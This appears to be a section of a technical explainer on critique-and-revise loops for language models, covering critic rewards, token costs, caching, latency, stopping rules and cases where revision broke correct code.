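A formal checker removes this kind of doubt. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers. But when Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but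 people who want to know why it is true still need a readable argument, which also has to be checked.

### Critics for open-ended writing

No checker can prove that an essay is good. Kim and colleagues found that a better critique helps little if the writer can't act on it, and they used that result to design a reward for critics called TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score).

A judge model reads the instruction, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, whether that aspect of the text improved, and whether everything stayed faithful to the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10.

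Simpler rewards can reinforce critiques that don't help the writer. Rewarding the critic whenever the revision is better gives it credit even when the writer ignored its advice and improved something else. If the reward depends only on how sensible the critique looks, the critic can earn it with advice the writer can't follow.

During training, the critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the same writer revises the draft in response to each. The critic learns to favour critiques that score above the average of the four. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter critic this way and tested it on WritingBench with Qwen3-8B as the writer. The first drafts averaged 72.33 points in every condition.

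| Feedback to the writer | Gain after one revision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| TAIScore critic's comments on a different text | 0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion weights | 1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for sensible critiques | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | 2.78 |

Revising without a critique produced about a third of the best gain. The rest depended on comments specific to the text being revised, since the same critic's comments on another text worked slightly worse than no comments. The small trained critic also outperformed an untrained one 15 times its size.

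A model marked these revisions, so the critic might only have learned what such judges like. To check this, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample of critiques, and it agreed with the original judge on the best of four critiques for 89.5% of the prompts. They also trained the writer to produce first drafts more like its successful revisions, and asked three students to compare its responses with those of other writers on 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. The majority preferred the trained writer to the original on 42 prompts and the original on three. The majority also preferred it to a writer trained with the large critic's help, by 35 prompts to 7.

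Kim and colleagues found that a critic worked best for the writer it had trained with. They trained three critics from the same starting model, each with a different writer, and tested how much each one improved Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised the score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the one trained with Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. A writer also changes as it learns, and alternating between training the critic and the writer raised the final score from 75.96 to 76.72.

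## Running the loop in practice: cost, delay and when to stop

DeepSeekMath-V2 can run more than half a million reviews on a single problem. Most applications are limited to a few rounds, and their developers have to decide whether each round is worth the cost and the wait.

### The bill for three rounds

Suppose a model has to improve a program. The instructions and existing code take up 6,000 tokens, each attempt takes 1,000 and each critique takes 500. The loop runs for three rounds as one growing conversation, so every call rereads everything before it. (The short requests for a critique or a rewrite are left out.)

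| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| First critique | 7,000 | 500 |
| Second attempt | 7,500 | 1,000 |
| Second critique | 8,500 | 500 |
| Third attempt | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Third critique | 10,000 | 500 |
| Fourth attempt | 10,500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 5,500 |

The model reads more than ten times as much as it writes. Write $L_x$, $L_y$ and $L_c$ for the lengths of the task, an attempt and a critique. Then $R$ rounds use

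$$\text{output} = (R+1)L_y + R\,L_c$$

$$\text{input} = (2R+1)L_x + R^2(L_y+L_c) + R\,L_y$$

The $R^2$ term comes from rereading old attempts and critiques. With ten rounds, the total input would be 286,000 tokens, and this term would account for more than half of it. If the loop passes on only the latest attempt and critique, the term disappears and total input grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

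Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens as of November 2026. At these rates, the three-round loop costs 34.4 cents, including 23.4 cents for input. A single attempt costs 4.4 cents, so the loop is almost eight times as expensive.

### What caching saves

Most of that input is text the model has already processed. With caching, the provider stores its work on a piece of text and reuses it when a later call begins with the same text. For Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, and each reuse costs $0.20 per million, a twentieth of the normal input price.

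| Part of the bill | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Output (5,500 tokens) | 11.0 cents | 11.0 cents |
| New input (10,500 tokens) | 4.2 cents | 5.3 cents |
| Repeated input (48,000 tokens) | 19.2 cents | 1.0 cents |
| Total | 34.4 cents | 17.2 cents |

Caching cuts the cost of the three rounds from 8.8, 10.0 and 11.2 cents to about 4 cents each, so a longer history adds little to the cost.

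The saving depends on how the developer arranges the prompts. The writer and critic can share stored text only if the shared material comes before the instructions for each role. The calls must also follow one another quickly. If a slow test suite let the stored text expire before every call, the loop would cost 40.3 cents, more than with no caching. Storing the text for an hour costs $8 per million tokens and would bring the total to 20.4 cents.

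Caching also makes fresh attempts cheaper, since they all begin with the same task. Seven would cost 17.7 cents if the first call stored the task before the others started. In this example, three rounds of critique therefore have to beat seven fresh attempts to justify their price. Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. All seven fresh attempts can go into one batch, while the loop would need seven batches, one after another.

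### Rounds have to wait for one another

The loop's steps must run one after another, because the critic needs a finished attempt and the next attempt needs the critique. At 50 tokens per second, the loop's 5,500 output tokens take 110 seconds, while seven fresh attempts run in parallel can finish in about 20 seconds. Anthropic's fast mode can generate tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. The loop would then cost 34 cents and take at least 44 seconds, still more than twice as long as the fresh attempts at normal speed.

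Agents that use tools have to wait for the tools as well as the model. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) ran Reflexion and several other kinds of agent on question answering, shopping, mathematics and programming in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. Agents with tools made about nine times as many model calls as a single step-by-step answer needs. On average, the model accounted for 69% of the delay and the tools for 30%. The model and the tools seldom ran at the same time, because the model had to choose a tool before the tool could run, and then needed the result to continue.

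The delay also varied more from one request to the next. When one request ran at a time, 95% of ordinary chatbot replies finished within 9.7 seconds. For a ReAct agent, 95% of requests finished within 20.7 seconds on HotPotQA and 50.8 seconds on WebShop. Kim and colleagues describe Reflexion's accuracy gains over this kind of agent as modest.

Caching reduces delay much less than it reduces cost. It cut the time spent processing input by 60%, but the total time for model calls fell by only about 16%, because generating output takes most of the time. The benefit was larger on a busy server, where processing one request's long input can delay the output of other requests. Caching let the ReAct agents on such a server handle 5.6 times as many requests per second.

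Energy use is harder to estimate from tokens alone, because an idle processor still draws power. In some of Kim and colleagues' tests, the graphics processor sat idle for up to 54.5% of the time while the agent waited for outside tools. Serving other requests during these gaps reduces the waste. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured energy directly on developers' tasks such as code generation and log analysis. A model without an agent loop used the least energy in most combinations of task and hardware, and a multi-agent setup never used the least. The choice of model also had a large effect, so a loop on a small model may use less energy than a single answer from a large model.

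### What loops have cost in experiments

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a proposal for evaluating business agents, reports costs for Reflexion and for a ReAct agent on GPT-4. Reflexion averaged 2.8 iterations per task and used 89,400 input tokens and 15,200 output tokens, which cost $5.12. The ReAct agent used slightly more than half as many tokens and cost $2.87. Reflexion spent a quarter of its running time on reflection. At Opus 5.5's prices without caching, Reflexion's tokens would cost about 66 cents, so token counts are a better guide than old dollar figures.

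Each round uses many more tokens when the model reasons at length. In *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of Self-Refine with Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The model used an average of 64,381 tokens per problem and solved 53.3% of them, compared with 46.7% for a single answer, a difference of two problems.

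Yuan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which solved 63.3% of problems with 10,280 tokens per problem. It briefly retrains part of the model on each question before answering, and the token count doesn't fully reflect that extra computation. On AIME 2024, the method took 1,168 seconds per problem, compared with 434 for a plain run. It may still use computing time more efficiently than Self-Refine, but using 84% fewer tokens doesn't mean it takes 84% less time or money.

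A fairer measure weights tokens by price. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) counts each input token as 0.17 output tokens, the ratio of input price to output price for GPT-5.4 mini. For Opus 5.5 the ratio is 0.2, so without caching the three-round loop above uses the equivalent of 17,200 output tokens, compared with 2,200 for one attempt.

Nolasque and colleagues used this measure to set budgets for 1,000 questions about financial reports. One system answered each question with a single call. The other planned its search for evidence, checked its answer with ordinary code, and repaired the answer if the budget allowed.

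| Budget, in output-equivalent tokens | Single call | Plan, check and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the system that plans and repairs used all its tokens on the plan and had none left for an answer. With 1,500 tokens or more, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than the single-call system. Most of that advantage may have come from planning, because the lead was already 3.4 points at 1,500 tokens, where the rules didn't allow any repairs. The single-call system made only one call however large its budget, so the experiment doesn't compare repair with a vote over several answers.

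### The price of one more correct answer

The cost of a loop's next round matters more than its total cost. Suppose the example loop uses caching and has the earlier illustrative fix and break rates. Its accuracy then rises from 60% to 65%, 68.75% and about 71.6% over three rounds.

| Round | Cost per task | Gain in accuracy | Cost per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 cents | 5.0 points | 80 cents |
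| 2 | 4.1 cents | 3.8 points | $1.09 |
| 3 | 4.1 cents | 2.8 points | $1.47 |

If a correct answer is worth one dollar, only the first round is worth its cost. The average cost over all three rounds, about $1.06 per extra correct answer, does not show this.

A fixed number of rounds is still a crude rule, because some tasks need more work than others. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* works out when to stop on each task separately. In its experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1 had to write efficient programs. After each round, a test suite gave the program a score $x$ between 0 and 1. A program that failed its tests scored 0, and a correct one scored higher if it used less time and memory. The loop kept the best program so far, so the score couldn't fall.

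The researchers first ran ten rounds on 50 tasks to measure the gains. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. The number of tokens per round stayed roughly constant, and each round cost about 1 cent with Haiku, 0.5 cents with Codex Mini and 0.25 cents with Flash-Lite.

### A single threshold

Let $\beta$ be the value of a perfect score and $c$ the cost of a round. If the loop stops after $\tau$ rounds with score $x_\tau$, its net value is

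$$\beta x_\tau - c\,\tau$$

The best decision at each point could depend on how many rounds remain. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, it doesn't. The same threshold applies in every round, and the loop should stop once the score reaches it. The proof also implies a simple way to find the threshold. The loop should stop when

$$\beta \times (\text{expected gain in score from one more round}) \le c$$

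Suppose a perfect program is worth $1, a round costs 4 cents, and each round is expected to close a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. A program that scores 0.5 has an expected gain of 0.125, worth 12.5 cents, so the loop should continue. At 0.84 the expected gain is 0.04, worth the 4 cents a round costs, so 0.84 is the threshold. If every round brought its expected gain, the score would go from 0.5 to 0.625, 0.719, 0.789 and 0.842, and the loop would stop after four rounds. If a perfect program were worth only 40 cents, the threshold would be 0.6 and the loop would stop after one round.

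The rule depends on several assumptions.

- Every round costs about the same.
- The expected gain depends only on the current score, not on the number or content of earlier attempts.
- A higher score now leads to an equal or higher expected score after the next round.
- The expected gain shrinks as the score rises.

The researchers based the last two on curves they fitted to their measurements. The second assumption looks the weakest in practice. A program that has failed once and a program that has failed nine times both score 0, so the rule assigns both the same large expected gain. But the earlier experiments on code repair showed that failed attempts often repeat the same wrong program. A loop that uses the rule therefore still needs a limit on rounds, and restarting when the model repeats itself would make sense.

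The researchers then tested the rule on 50 new tasks, with up to ten rounds each. They compared it with fixed limits of one to six rounds and with another adaptive rule that tries out several thresholds. The single threshold had the highest average net value for all three models at all four values of $\beta$. The best fixed limit changed with $\beta$, and a developer wouldn't know it in advance. Some of the advantage over fixed limits presumably came from not revising programs that were already good.

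This is good evidence for the rule when a task has a reliable test suite. The evidence doesn't apply to a loop in which the model scores its own work, because a revision can then score higher without being better.

### Stopping without a test suite

When there is no outside score, the simplest option is to let the critic end the loop. In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reply "CONFIRMED" if it found nothing to correct. They compared this method with three others on 500 questions each from BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), GSM8K and MATH.

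| Method | Tokens per question | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 890 | 73.8% | 93.6% | 26.2% |
| Vote over three answers | 2,670 | 74.5% | 96.8% | 35.6% |
| Self-Refine, fixed length | 2,650 | 71.2% | 97.0% | 36.8% |
| Loop that stops on "CONFIRMED" | 1,050 | 74.0% | 97.8% | 40.4% |

Stopping early saved about 60% of the tokens without losing accuracy. The large gain on MATH warrants some caution, because 26.2% is a very low score for a 2026 model and may reflect unfinished or unreadable first answers.

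On BIG-Bench Hard, the critic confirmed 84% of the first answers. In the example loop, a task that ends after one critique costs 6.6 cents. If 84% of tasks ended there and the rest ran all three rounds, the average would be 8.3 cents, about half the price of always running three.

But the critic also confirmed about three-fifths of the wrong answers, so its confirmation was weak evidence that an answer was right. A numerical confidence score was even less useful. Yu and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence and tried stopping the loop at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. At every threshold, the loop stopped immediately on all 100 questions, although roughly a fifth of the answers were wrong.

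Agreement between samples may be a better signal than stated confidence. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) samples several possible next actions for an agent in a web browser and uses extra computation only when they disagree. This still requires several samples at each step, but most of the tokens in this work were input, so caching the shared prompt would make the samples much cheaper.

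When the task is writing, a program can measure how much the text changes between rounds and stop the loop once the changes become small. This avoids extra rounds of trivial edits. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised abstracts of machine-learning papers, making most of its edits in the first few rounds and only small changes later. Small changes don't show that the text is good, since a model can settle on a version that still contains a mistake.

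### Training a model to stop

Developers can also train a model to decide when to stop. In *IterCAD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn engineering drawings into programs that build the object in design software. They made 22,000 training examples, some with correct programs and some with planted errors such as a missing hole or the wrong depth. The models learned to answer "STOP" when the program was correct and to repair it when it wasn't. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them mainly for the accuracy of the final shape, with a smaller reward for stopping at the right time.

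The table shows results with a limit of four turns, including the first draft. Overlap is the share of volume that the finished shape and the correct shape have in common.

| Model | Stopped by turn two | Stopped by turn three | Average time, one turn → loop | Overlap, one turn → loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.8% | 98.9% | 0.338 → 0.397 s | 89.9 → 91.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.4% | 96.5% | 0.258 → 0.435 s | 83.2 → 85.1% |

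For Qwen3.5-9B, the loop added only 17% to the average time. In training, the model always continued after its first draft, so stopping at turn two probably means it reviewed the draft once and accepted it. A reply containing little more than "STOP" takes little time to generate. The other model stopped almost as early, but its average time rose by 69%, so the number of turns alone doesn't reliably predict delay.

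A third of a second is also very short for a model of this size to write a program. The times are probably averages over many drawings processed together, in which case a person would wait longer for a single drawing. The loop contributed little to the final accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B scored 57.4% in one turn before it learned to revise and stop. The full training raised this one-turn score to 89.9%, and the extra turns added 1.7 points.

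### Fifty-one broken programs

Revising every answer can be worse than not revising at all. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write programs for the 164 HumanEval tasks and then review each one in a second call. At first, 156 programs were correct. The second call fixed four programs and broke 51, so accuracy fell from 95.1% to 66.5%. It also used 2.7 times as many tokens as asking once. Only eight programs needed fixing, so breaking even 3% of the correct ones would have cancelled out the four repairs.

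Prajapati and Mohite then added a "confidence gate" to decide whether the second call was needed. It skipped 163 of the 164 reviews, and accuracy stayed at 95.1%. But the gate checked only whether the response contained a complete block of code, which a wrong program can pass as easily as a right one. It therefore prevented the damage by turning the loop off almost entirely. An earlier version treated phrases such as "might be" as signs of doubt, but these are common in code comments, and it flagged all 164 responses as uncertain.

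Further tests showed that the damage came mainly from the wording of the second prompt.

| Second call | Mended | Broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, must present the final function again | 4 | 51 | 66.5% |
| Always, neutral wording | 2 | 0 | 96.3% |
| Gate, rewrite only for a specific bug | 0 | 0 | 95.1% |
| Gate, must present the final function again | 0 | 1 | 94.5% |

The best version had no gate. It beat the first attempts by only two programs, which could be chance, but the difference between no broken programs and 51 is too large to be chance. A critique prompt should let the model leave its work unchanged, and if the model does so, the loop should return the original text instead of asking the model to copy it out.

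On 500 GSM8K questions, the second call corrected five wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. Its output averaged 39 tokens, compared with 807 on HumanEval, so the model was evidently confirming most of its mathematics answers and rewriting most of its programs.

### Choices for a working system

In commercial products, the most clearly documented loop is one where the model responds to tool results. According to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex both build on ReAct, so the model sees test results and error messages as it works, with or without a separate written critique. Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. It costs 58 cents, or about 43 cents if 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache. Both figures include 8 cents for running the session.

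Any loop needs a limit on rounds, and a spending limit is also useful. Before each call, Nolasque and colleagues' system counted the tokens in the prompt, set aside enough for the longest permitted reply, and refused the call if the total would exceed the budget. A critique loop should set aside enough for a whole round. In the example loop, a limit of 15 cents would cover the third critique but not the rewrite that follows, so the 1.7 cents spent on the critique would be wasted.

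The system should save every attempt and return the best one, judged by an outside check if possible. If two attempts score the same, the earlier one is usually the safer choice, because nothing shows that the revision helped. Without an outside check, comparing the attempts with their order hidden is safer than relying on the scores the model gave along the way.

Developers also need to record what the loop does, because the final accuracy doesn't show whether the critic ever triggered a revision. In Mirzaei's experiments, the smallest model never did. It helps to log the share of tasks revised, the length of each critique and rewrite, the reason for stopping, and whether a new attempt repeats an old one. On a sample with known answers, the log should also count how many answers the loop fixed and how many it broke. A few dozen HumanEval tasks would have been enough to show that the second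 call was breaking about a third of the correct programs.

The last safeguard is an outside check before the system acts on its answer. The check doesn't always need another model or a known answer. Nolasque and colleagues used a program to check that the cited figures existed, the arithmetic matched the answer, and the units and dates were consistent. For code, the check can be a test suite that the agent can't edit. For a payment or a message to a customer, a person may have to do the check.

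Retrying is also riskier outside a benchmark. ALFWorld put every object back before Reflexion's next attempt, but a real shop doesn't cancel an order when an agent starts over. If the agent places an order and the confirmation times out, a second attempt could buy the item twice. The agent should revise its plan before it acts, and after an unclear failure it should check what the first attempt did before retrying.
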